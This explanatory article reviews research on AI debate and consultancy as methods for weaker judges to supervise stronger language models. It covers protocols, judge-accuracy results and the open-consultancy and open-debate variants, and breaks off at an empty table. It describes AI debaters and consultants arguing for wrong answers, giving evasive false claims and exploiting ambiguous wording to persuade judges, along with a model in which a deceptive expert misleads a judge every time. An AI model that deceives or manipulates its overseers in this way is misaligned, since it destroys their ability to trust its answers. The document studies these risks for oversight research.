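# AI debate without a hidden text: experiments on maths, closed questions, self-chosen positions and contested claims

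## How AI debate works, and why early tests hid a text from the judge

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot reliably answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which aims to keep human feedback accurate as AI systems become more capable than the people who give it. It differs from "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a question to improve their own answers, without a weaker judge to convince.

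Developers need such a method because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they preferred. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, training rewards the model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is.

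### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The game is meant for training models. Copies of a model play each other many times, and the learning process reinforces whatever wins. The trained model can then give its opening answer without a debate.

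The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a lying agent will keep meeting opponents that can expose it, and both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

In the first example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of objection and reply until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither agent lists every consideration about beaches, weather and cost.

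Debate is appealing in theory because a judge with limited computing power can use it to settle very hard problems. In the theoretical model, the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a supporting argument x for H to check, H can settle problems of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then make any reply y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which asks whether some argument survives every reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With a polynomial number of turns, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

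For example, two agents can debate how many primes there are below an enormous number. One agent states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

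The theorem assumes perfect play, which may not be achievable. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted that the honest side could need an exponential number of steps under the original framework, and designed protocols that need only a polynomial number. A theorem also can't establish whether people judge well enough. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency of people to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

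### What counts as helping

Experimenters usually choose questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final decision matches the correct answer. Random guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy on average. Apart from that reference point, an accuracy figure means little without a comparison, and most of the experiments use one or both of two baselines.

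In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the options, then answers without help. If debate beats this baseline, the arguments gave the judge something it did not have or could not work out. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, one AI advises the judge and has no opponent. In the assigned form, the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces a single expert who may be lying.

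A win over assigned consultancy shows that hearing an opposing case protects the judge from an unreliable adviser, but the judge might do at least as well with no adviser. A judge would score exactly 50% if it believed every consultant, however much it knew beforehand, and real judges tend to believe consultants. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. They also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one consultant for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's case. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so debate's lead came more from hearing both sides than from rebuttal.

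In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore call consultancy a weak baseline that is probably easy to beat. They would count a clear win over direct answering as strong evidence for debate. Most experiments also depart from the 2018 proposal, which let the agents choose their answers, by assigning sides so that one agent always defends the wrong answer. Two later variants, open consultancy and open debate, restore that choice.

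### The reading-comprehension record to early 2024

Most of the early evidence comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories. The first studies found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with the passage, plus a human-written argument for each of two answers. Excerpts chosen by the writers raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges chose correctly about 72% of the time with the arguments and about 75% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

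Michael and colleagues did not let judges open the story at all, and recruited debaters mostly from New York University's debate team. This time debate beat consultancy by ten points, though there was no such difference when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate also beat consultancy with AI debaters, both when people judged and when models did.

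| Study | Debaters | Judge | Direct answering | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, for example by generating up to 32 candidate arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. They measured each debater's success with judges using Elo ratings, as in chess. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, whereas in consultancy it fell as the consultants grew more persuasive. This was the most encouraging result of the period, because it suggested that debate would improve as models did. Arnesen and colleagues later trained a model to win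 debates on the same dataset, and judge accuracy rose by four points.

### Supplying evidence and pointing at a step

In all of the experiments in the table, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so they could help the judge directly by quoting it. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word. Removing the quotations and leaving only arguments lowered the judges' accuracy, since a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of the story that suited it. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The most common cause of human judges' errors, present in 67% of them, was that the debater on the right side had picked poor evidence.

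When the judge can already see everything, a debater has no such evidence to offer, but it can still direct the judge to a step that the judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a process that eventually zooms in on an easily verifiable claim.

In an invented problem, a tank contains 240 litres of water. A pump removes a quarter of it, then a third of what is left, and then someone pours in 30 litres. How much water is in the tank at the end? The options are 150 litres, which is correct, and 130 litres.

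The debater for 130 argues that a quarter of 240 is 60 and a third is 80, so the pump takes out 140 litres and leaves 100, and the last 30 litres make 130. The debater for 150 only needs to challenge the 80, because the pump took a third of the 180 litres that were left, which is 60. Its opponent can reply that a third of 240 is 80, or that the rest of the calculation adds up. Both replies are true, but neither answers the objection. The judge can settle the dispute by rereading one phrase of the question and dividing 180 by 3, without needing any new facts from the debaters.

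Debate helps a judge that makes mistakes on the full calculation but can check a single step once somebody points to it. A judge that does such sums reliably would have answered 150 anyway, so a debate can only leave that answer alone or talk the judge out of it. A judge that cannot divide 180 by 3, or does not understand that "what is left" means the reduced amount, hears one side say 60 and the other say 80, and has little to go on except tone.

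Debate has less room to help when the judge is already accurate alone. Let *k* be the judge's accuracy alone, *f* the share of its wrong answers that debate corrects, and *m* the share of its right answers that debate overturns. Accuracy after debate is *k*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *k*)*f*, so the gain over direct answering is (1 − *k*)*f* − *km*. If debate corrects half of the errors and overturns 5% of the right answers, a judge that starts at 50% gains 22.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% gains half a point. Hiding a story from the judge lowers *k* towards 50%, and verified quotations raise *f*, so a large gain on QuALITY is roughly what one should expect.

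It is much less clear how well pointing at a step works for long, unfamiliar arguments. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never met. One agent names a particular lemma as the first mistake, and the debate narrows to one inference that the judge can check as plain logic, without knowing what the terms mean. Because the agent committed to the *first* mistake, it cannot keep switching to new ones. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand.

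### Information gaps and capability gaps

In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge could not see, so that extra knowledge could stand in for better reasoning. Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw six pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying agent took turns choosing them. Part of that rise came from the rules, which made the liar commit to one false digit in advance and left the judge only two options. When any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, the judge was right 74.4% of the time.

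By 2024 there were stronger reasons to try a capability gap, a difference in skill or knowledge between debaters and judge when both see the same material. Khan and colleagues had tried this without success. When Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, debate gave no improvement over the judge's own answers. When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks. They suspected that the weaker judge could not weigh the arguments well enough. They also found that a debater assigned a false answer in maths or general knowledge often could not build a case and conceded. Such concessions inflate judge accuracy without testing the judge, who can easily reject an answer that its own debater has given up. Long stories were more convenient for testing debate because they contain quotations that can make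 a wrong answer look plausible.

Hiding a text is a convenient way to create a gap between debaters and judge, but that gap can be closed by showing the judge the text. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, a model judge that had read the story scored 92.5%, compared with 76% through debate. A gap in skill can't be closed this way. The supervisor of a very capable system might have every document the system has and still be unable to follow its reasoning, and a quotation tool can't verify an inference the way it verifies a quotation. Kenton and colleagues therefore argue that the gap in experiments should ideally come from differences in capability as well as in access to information.

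Hiding a text from the judge is partly realistic. A model may draw on far more reading than any supervisor could get through, and Michael and colleagues compare their stories, which are too long to fit into a debate, to the source material behind hard scientific questions. But as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, much of what a model knows is stored in its parameters, with no text to cite. When Kenton and colleagues ran debates without a hidden text later in 2024, with weaker models judging stronger ones, debate's advantage over direct answering shrank to little or nothing.

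## The first broad test, July 2024: closed questions in maths, science and logic

Khan and colleagues had already tried debate without a hidden text, in tests reported in an appendix. When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, they compared the judge's accuracy with the best result from four ways of prompting a single GPT-4: asking it outright, showing it five solved examples first, asking it to reason step by step, and asking it to plan before answering. Debate did worse than this baseline on nine of ten benchmarks. Using the best of four results slightly favours the baseline, because the highest score will be partly due to chance, but that probably doesn't explain nine losses.

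The one win came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. A model's first answer may well be the misconception, which would give an opponent something to correct. GPT-4 alone answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on every dataset that Khan and colleagues had tried, so they chose a harder one, GPQA, a set of expert-written biology, physics and chemistry questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. There the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case and so didn't help the judge. This was an impression from reading debates, not a measured result, but it points to a practical difficulty, because a useful test needs questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. Khan and colleagues had also failed to get a gain with Claude 2 as a weaker judge, and recommended trying again once stronger models came out.

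### Nine tasks and four judges

In July 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, with nine tasks of 128 questions each and about five million calls to language models. Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the debater and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Even the strongest of these is far behind the models of 2026. Their ranking as judges roughly matched their general ability, with Gemma 7B at the bottom, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 about level, and Pro 1.5 at the top.

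Three of the nine tasks kept a hidden text: QuALITY; BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA in which only the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Five of the other six used closed questions, which have fixed options, a known correct answer and no source passage. The sixth added images that both the debaters and the judge could see. In every task, the judge chose between two options.

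| Task | Questions | Where the wrong option came from |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and college questions on many subjects | A random wrong answer from the dataset |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | A random wrong answer from the dataset |
| GPQA | Very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry | A random wrong answer from the dataset |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | The correct reasoning with its statements negated |
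| GSM8KQA | Primary-school maths problems in words | A program by Gemini Pro 1.0 that gives the wrong number |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | A random wrong answer from the dataset |

The choice of wrong option affects how hard the judge's job is, because one picked at random may be easy to rule out. Khan and colleagues had used the most tempting wrong answer for their questions about stories.

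The logic and maths tasks needed more work. A PrOntoQA puzzle gives a list of premises, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion follows, such as "Fae is not herbivorous". Each of the two options is a whole chain of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues made the wrong chain by swapping "is" and "is not", so a debater can point to the particular statements that contain errors.

For GSM8KQA, the researchers had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 short Python programs for each word problem. They ran the programs and kept one that produced the right number and one that didn't. The wrong option was therefore a mistake Pro 1.0 had actually made, so when Pro 1.0 was the judge, it was judging its own mistake.

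Each debate lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. The debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could see the other's argument for that round. Their instructions were to make an opening case in the first round, list and attack the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's attacks in the third. Both could think in private before writing. For each turn, Pro 1.5 produced four candidate arguments and picked the most persuasive. The judge read the finished transcript and named an option without writing out any reasoning.

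In consultancy, the judge questioned the consultant between rounds, and Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once for each answer. They also tried versions in which the AI chose its own side.

### Debate against consultancy

On the closed questions, judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. Until then, researchers had shown this only for questions about a hidden text, where the judge depends on the debaters for facts.

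An exchange about the board game Go shows how a judge can expose a lone consultant's false claim by questioning it. The question, from TruthfulQA, is when an AI first beat a professional player. The consultant, defending the wrong answer, claims that a program did so in 1996. The judge asks for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source. The consultant replies that a program called Handtalk beat a professional in the 1990s, but names no opponent. Asked again, it writes that such records are hard to find. The judge, which has no source to check, takes the evasion as a sign that the claim is false and picks the correct answer.

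Not every consultant is so easy to catch, and in the main experiment the judge had to get through the same process on every question with an adviser that was wrong half the time. On the image task, Kenton and colleagues found that consultancy was worse than direct answering as well as worse than debate, so there the judge did better without an adviser. (They call these differences significant in the main text, but an appendix names the image task as the exception to debate's clear lead over consultancy.)

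The comparison between debate and consultancy was uneven in two respects. Khan and colleagues had let consultants write twice as many words per turn as each debater, so the judge read equally long transcripts. Kenton and colleagues gave everyone 150 words per turn, so three rounds of debate supplied up to 900 words of argument and three rounds of consultancy only 450. This probably didn't matter much, because cutting debates to a single round, with at most 300 words of argument, didn't significantly change accuracy. The second difference is harder to dismiss, because they told the consultant, but not the debaters, that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

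### Debate against direct answering

Whether debate beat direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Closed questions | Questions with a hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate worse | Debate no better |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Debate better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Debate better |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate worse | Debate better |

Only Pro 1.5 could judge the image task, since the other three could not take images. The difference between debate and direct answering was not significant there either (p = 0.11).

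Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative judges because both are weaker than the debaters but not hopeless. Based on these two judges, they conclude that debate helps slightly or not at all.

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Kenton and colleagues estimated it with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the debate and direct-answering results within each question and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap at least as big as the real one. They treated p-values below 0.05 as significant. GPT-3.5's result is significant at 0.037 and Pro 1.0's is not at 0.1, but these values are not far apart, and the results don't establish that debate helps one judge more than the other. GPT-3.5's result is also one of four comparisons on closed questions. A common correction for making four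 comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and the result would not be significant at that level.

The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The five closed tasks have 640 questions in total. If hearing a debate changes whether the judge is right on a fifth of them, in either direction, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.2 ÷ 640), or 1.8 percentage points. A difference would then have to reach about 3.5 points to be significant, so a real gain of two points would usually go undetected. "Small or no benefit" is therefore a fairer summary than "no benefit", which would claim too much.

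The significance tests pool all five closed tasks, and GSM8KQA, the maths task, supplies only a fifth of the questions, so none of the p-values above applies to maths in particular. On the same assumption as before, a single task of 128 questions would need a difference of nearly eight points to reach significance, so one task can look much better or worse than the average by luck.

GSM8KQA is still close to what advocates of debate have in mind, because the judge sees two short programs and a debater can point to the line where one goes wrong. But these are primary-school problems, and a judge that can already solve them can gain little from a debate. Debate has more room to help on the hard science questions of GPQA, but only if the debaters know the answer and can explain it to a judge that doesn't.

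### Changes to the setup

A null result may only mean that the experimenters ran debate badly, so Kenton and colleagues changed several details of the procedure, one at a time. Almost none of these changes affected accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues first cut the number of rounds from three to one and found no significant effect. The debaters take their turns simultaneously, so with one round the judge reads two opening statements and no replies. The lack of effect fits the "double consultancy" result of Arnesen and colleagues, in which reading two separate cases gave the judge most of the benefit of debate. It fits less well with the 2018 proposal, in which rebuttals are supposed to narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for debate, but add that models trained to debate might learn to make better use of later rounds.

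Kenton and colleagues also let the debaters submit their first attempt at each argument instead of the best of four. Accuracy did not fall by much, so careless arguments are a less likely explanation for the weak results. But the selection was mild compared with Khan and colleagues' main experiments, which generated 16 candidates and used a model that matched the model judge to choose among them. Here the debater model made the choice. The four candidates may have been too alike, or Pro 1.5 may have been poor at predicting what a weaker judge would find convincing. Kenton and colleagues were still disappointed, because picking the most persuasive of several arguments is an easier substitute for training a debater to persuade. In a separate analysis of persuasiveness, they found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly.

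To see whether judges did badly because the task was unfamiliar, Kenton and colleagues showed them six solved examples before the real question. This brought no significant improvement, and Gemma 7B often got worse. On debates about maths, QuALITY and the hidden-text version of GPQA, it failed to give a usable answer, apparently because the prompt had become too long.

They next asked judges to reason in writing before answering. This is usually an easy way to improve a model's performance on maths and logic, but here it did not consistently raise accuracy in any of the protocols, and sometimes lowered it. They suggest that a weak judge that writes its own reasoning may give less attention to the better reasoning in front of it. If so, the judges had been benefiting from the debaters' arguments. The result also counters the objection that a judge forced to answer at once is an unfairly weak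 baseline for debate.

Judges were about as accurate when the debaters took turns as when both wrote at once, and the difference was again not significant. Taking turns could have given Bob an unfair advantage, because Alice wrote first and he had the last word in every round.

The most suggestive check found that judges often favoured the answer in one position, first or second, regardless of content, and did this more in debate than in the other protocols. Presenting each question in both orders left the average accuracy unchanged. Suppose a judge gets 80% right alone, but reading a debate makes it choose by position on one question in ten. It gets half of those right, so its accuracy falls to 77% even if the arguments never mislead it. A stronger position bias would therefore put debate at a disadvantage whatever the quality of the arguments.

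### When the judge missed a correct objection

Kenton and colleagues then read 24 closed-question debates in which Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA and twelve from TruthfulQA.

The judge made a logical error in 11 of the 12 logic debates. Often the debater on the right side had already identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to act on it. This is discouraging because the puzzles should strongly favour debate. Their premises are short and complete, the false statement differs from a true one by a single "not", and no specialist knowledge is necessary. If debate works by directing the judge to a step it can check, it ought to work here. Experiments in 2026 returned to code and logic to find out when a critic helps a weaker judge.

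The judge was the weak point in the logic puzzles, but Khan and colleagues had found that in debates about a hidden text, human judges went wrong mainly because the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Some of this difference may arise because the judge in the logic puzzles was a model. Reading only the failures also can't show how often a correct objection persuaded the judge. That would require counting the cases in which the judge was wrong alone and right after the debate.

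The TruthfulQA errors had more varied causes. In six of the twelve, the question was ambiguous, and the debater on the wrong side won by interpreting it in a way that suited its answer. Two errors came from plainly weak arguments by the debater on the right side, and one from the judge's faulty logic. In another, the dispute couldn't be settled without outside information. In the last two, the judge was inattentive, and the debater on the wrong side got it to focus on only part of the question.

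If half of the errors come from ambiguous wording, accuracy on TruthfulQA partly measures how well debaters exploit loose phrasing. Supervisors using debate would need to worry about this, but it is a separate problem from whether a weak judge can follow an argument in maths or science.

### Why debate helped some judges and hurt others

On closed questions, the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate, while the two in between gained a little or nothing. This was the first evidence across several models that the effect of debate without a hidden text depends on the strength of the judge. A judge can gain from debate only if it makes mistakes alone and can use a correction, so debate may work best for judges of intermediate strength. Four judges, two of them about equally good, are too few to establish this pattern, and they also came from different developers. Kenton and colleagues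 explain the weakest judge's loss and the strongest judge's loss separately.

They think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn anything valuable from the debates. The hidden-text tasks support this, since Gemma 7B did no better with debates than without help, even though the debaters could quote the relevant passage and a tool confirmed the quotations. But if the debates had had no effect on Gemma 7B, it would have matched its unaided accuracy on closed questions. Its accuracy was lower, so the debates must have misled or confused it. Confusion is a plausible part of the explanation because Gemma 7B has trouble with long prompts.

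Pro 1.5 did not gain from debate on closed questions because the judge and debaters were the same model, so the debaters had no advantage over the judge. When the same debaters had an article that Pro 1.5 could not see, it did gain from debate, so it could learn from a debate that contained something new. The lack of an advantage does not explain a loss in accuracy, however. As Khan and colleagues had pointed out, a judge that already knows as much as the debaters could ignore them and keep its own answer. Pro 1.5 did not always do so, and it gave up some correct answers because of the debaters' arguments.

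Debaters may also be able to help a judge that is as capable as they are. In this experiment, the debaters thought in private and chose among four drafts, while the judge had to answer at once. The debaters had therefore done much more work on each question, and debate is supposed to pass on advantages like this to the judge.

The remaining explanation is that developers tune language models to answer questions, and hardly ever to decide who won an argument. They also often choose tuning methods by how well the resulting models score on question-answering benchmarks. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this favours direct answering, and that modest training in judging might reverse the result. Their explanation fits the stronger position bias in debate and the correct objections that the judge ignored in the logic puzzles, but the experiment could not test it because they trained no judges.

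### Training the judge

Later in 2024, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (George and colleagues, 2024) provided a direct test using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers. Copies of GPT-4o then debated for three turns, with one side defending that answer and the other defending the correct one.

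George and colleagues fine-tuned the judges, which were existing models, on 500 debate transcripts with the correct answers attached. As a baseline, they fine-tuned "blind" judges on the same questions and answers without the debates. This is a fair test of the training explanation because both kinds of judge had practised their own task on the same material. The researchers then tested both on 1,000 questions, showing each debate in both orders to cancel out position bias.

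| Judge and condition | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4o | 69.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4o, best of four arguments | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini judging GPT-4o | 73.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini judging GPT-4o, best of four arguments | 73.0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-3.5 judging itself | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o mini judging itself | 73.0% | 77.7% |
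| GPT-4o judging itself | 79.8% | 82.9% (not significant) |

With the best arguments, the two weaker judges gained between six and seven points. An ordinary GPT-3.5 judge without this training never beat the blind judge, whichever model was debating. So the kind of judge that had barely benefited from debate in July could benefit after training on a few hundred examples. Arnesen and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that debate can work beyond reading comprehension.

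The results also complicate the claim that debate helps only when the debaters are more capable than the judge. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself and four to six points from debates between copies of GPT-4o, as one would expect if stronger debaters help a judge more. But GPT-4o mini gained 4.7 points from debates between copies of itself, about three quarters of what it gained from GPT-4o's debates with ordinary sampling, so most of its improvement did not depend on a more capable debater.

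One possible reason is that the blind judge saw only a question and two options, while the other judge read several paragraphs of reasoning about them. Any competent discussion of the problem might help a judge that has learned to read it, even without disagreement. A comparison with trained judges of consultancy, or with trained judges that write their own reasoning, could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having any reasoning to read, but George and colleagues ran neither.

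The benefits of training carried over only to a limited extent. Debate had failed on GPQA with prompted judges, as it had for Khan and colleagues, and the dataset is too small to train on. When George and colleagues trained a judge on debates between models of mixed ability, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o, the gain disappeared, presumably because the judge learned to ignore the arguments. In an online discussion of the work, one reader worried that a judge trained only on GPT-4o's debates might do worse with other debaters because their style was unfamiliar, which would make weaker debaters look less informative than they are. Training also requires questions with known answers, so a supervisor who wanted to use debate on questions nobody can answer would have to train the judge on easier ones and hope that its skill carried over.

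## Letting the debater choose its side, 2024 to 2025

Experimenters assign sides so that they know how often an AI will defend the wrong answer. In ordinary use, a model chooses its own answer and explains why. A capable model will usually be right, and a supervisor who knows this has good reason to agree with it. The danger is that a weak judge will also endorse the model's answer when the model is mistaken or lying.

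Assigned consultancy represents this danger poorly. The consultant argues for the wrong answer much more often than a good model would, and does so on easy and hard questions alike. A model that chooses its own answer is wrong mainly on hard questions, where a weak judge is also least likely to notice the error. In 2024 researchers proposed two protocols in which the AI picks its own side, open consultancy and open debate.

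### Open consultancy as a rival to debate

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) described a method, close to ordinary RLHF, for training an expert model that its developers do not trust. The expert picks one of two answers and writes a justification. A weaker, trusted judge reads the justification and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate becomes the expert's reward. After training, the developers accept whichever answer the expert picks.

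Open consultancy, which lets an untrusted model choose which answer to argue for, depends on much the same assumption as debate, that the truth is easier to defend. Roger writes *c*<sub>c</sub> for how convincing the best case for the correct answer is to the judge, and *c*<sub>i</sub> for how convincing the best case for the incorrect answer is. A model trained to maximise its reward has to argue for the truth if *c*<sub>c</sub> is higher, even if it would otherwise deceive the judge, but is rewarded for arguing for the falsehood if *c*<sub>i</sub> is higher. If the two are equal, assigned consultancy still gets the right answer half the time, while open consultancy with a deceptive model can be wrong every time. Roger thinks this advantage matters little, because anyone who knew that the judge could not tell the answers apart could do as well by tossing a coin.

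Roger also used a simple model to argue that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. Suppose *c*<sub>c</sub> averages ε and *c*<sub>i</sub> averages −ε, and both vary with standard deviation σ in ways the expert cannot predict. The judge of a debate sees one argument of each kind and picks the more convincing one, which is the correct one with probability Φ(√2 ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that is about 56%. An open consultant has to choose a side before it knows how convincing a particular argument will be. Its best policy is always to defend the correct answer, because *c*<sub>c</sub> is slightly higher on average, so it is right every time.

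In the model, an argument is equally convincing whether the judge reads it alone or beside the opposing argument. Roger called this assumption somewhat unrealistic, and a researcher who replied to the post thought it left out the whole point of debate. The researcher could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who read only one might accept it. A judge who reads both has to choose between them, and can use each to look for the flaw in the other. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate for very capable AIs, but thought it unclear for which tasks this would start to matter.

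Maths may be one area where choosing a side helps. If the answer depends on a long calculation, a debater that is assigned its side and calculates honestly will find half the time that the result supports its opponent. Training would then discourage it from doing the calculation in front of the judge. An open consultant can calculate first and then defend the answer it gets.

One of the researchers behind the earlier debate experiments also replied, explaining why they had assigned sides. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything it says, without supervising it. Making the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time removes that option, so it is easier to see how much the judge learns from each method. The researcher added that a model trained through debate would also learn to pick the answer most likely to win, so the fair comparison for open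 consultancy would be a debate in which the AI chooses its side too.

### Sorting existing transcripts

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison in their July 2024 study. They define open debate as a debate in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and its opponent must defend the other answer.

They ran no new debates or consultations for this. They took the answer that Gemini Pro 1.5, the model that had played debater and consultant, gave to each question when asked directly, and kept the consultancy transcripts in which it had argued for that answer. The debates needed no such selection. One of the two debaters had always defended the answer that Pro 1.5 preferred, so the researchers only had to mark which one. (An early release of the results went by the judge's direct answer instead, an error that they later corrected.)

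Open debate uses the same debates as assigned debate, with the model's preferred side labelled, so overall judge accuracy must be the same in both. The labels make it possible to measure how often the judge agrees with the model's preferred answer, and whether it agrees less often when that answer is wrong. In consultancy, letting the model choose its side does change overall accuracy, because it removes most of the cases in which the consultant defended a wrong answer. Pro 1.5 preferred the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images.

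Letting the model choose its side is an easy way to find out whether judges endorse its honest mistakes. It can't show much about lies, because the model never chose a false answer in the hope that the judge would believe it. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending answers they thought false. The judge did not know that the consultant was defending its own preferred answer, so it had no reason to trust that consultant more than one that had been assigned an answer. In practice a supervisor would know, and would probably agree with the model more often.

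The experiment also left out the training that Roger considered essential. Roger gave open consultancy a 70% chance of beating debate on the QuALITY stories, and a 50% chance on GPQA's hard science questions, if the expert was trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment reused transcripts of untrained consultants, so it cannot settle either prediction.

### When the model was right and when it was wrong

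With open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the consultant had chosen the correct answer and did badly when it had not. Kenton and colleagues say the judge was equally convinced in both cases. With open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Presumably the judge trusts a consultant more because nobody has challenged it.

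Judges' accuracy when the debater chose the wrong answer was measured on few questions. Pro 1.5 preferred the wrong answer on about 102 of the 640 closed questions and 37 of the 128 image questions. If the true accuracy were 50%, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points for the closed questions and sixteen for the image questions. A large difference between the protocols would still be clear with margins this wide, but small differences between judges could be due to chance.

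An appendix compares open consultancy with the assigned form. Judges did about equally well in both when the consultant defended the correct answer, but did worse in open consultancy when it defended a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions Pro 1.5 gets wrong are harder than average, whereas an assigned consultant often has to defend a wrong answer to an easy question. If so, assigned consultancy exaggerates how well a weak judge catches a model's real mistakes, even though researchers had intended it as a worst case.

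### How much debate has to gain

Whether open debate beats open consultancy overall depends on how often the model is right. If it chooses correctly with probability *p*, then

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the model is wrong).

Suppose debate lowers the judge's accuracy by *L* points when the model is right and raises it by *G* points when the model is wrong. The two protocols tie when (1 − *p*)*G* = *pL*, so debate has to gain *p*/(1 − *p*) points on the wrong choices for each point it loses on the right ones. On closed questions this ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.16, or 5.25, so a loss of four points when the model is right requires a gain of 21 points when it is wrong for the protocols to tie.

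| Type of question | Model chose correctly | Gain needed per point lost | Overall judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
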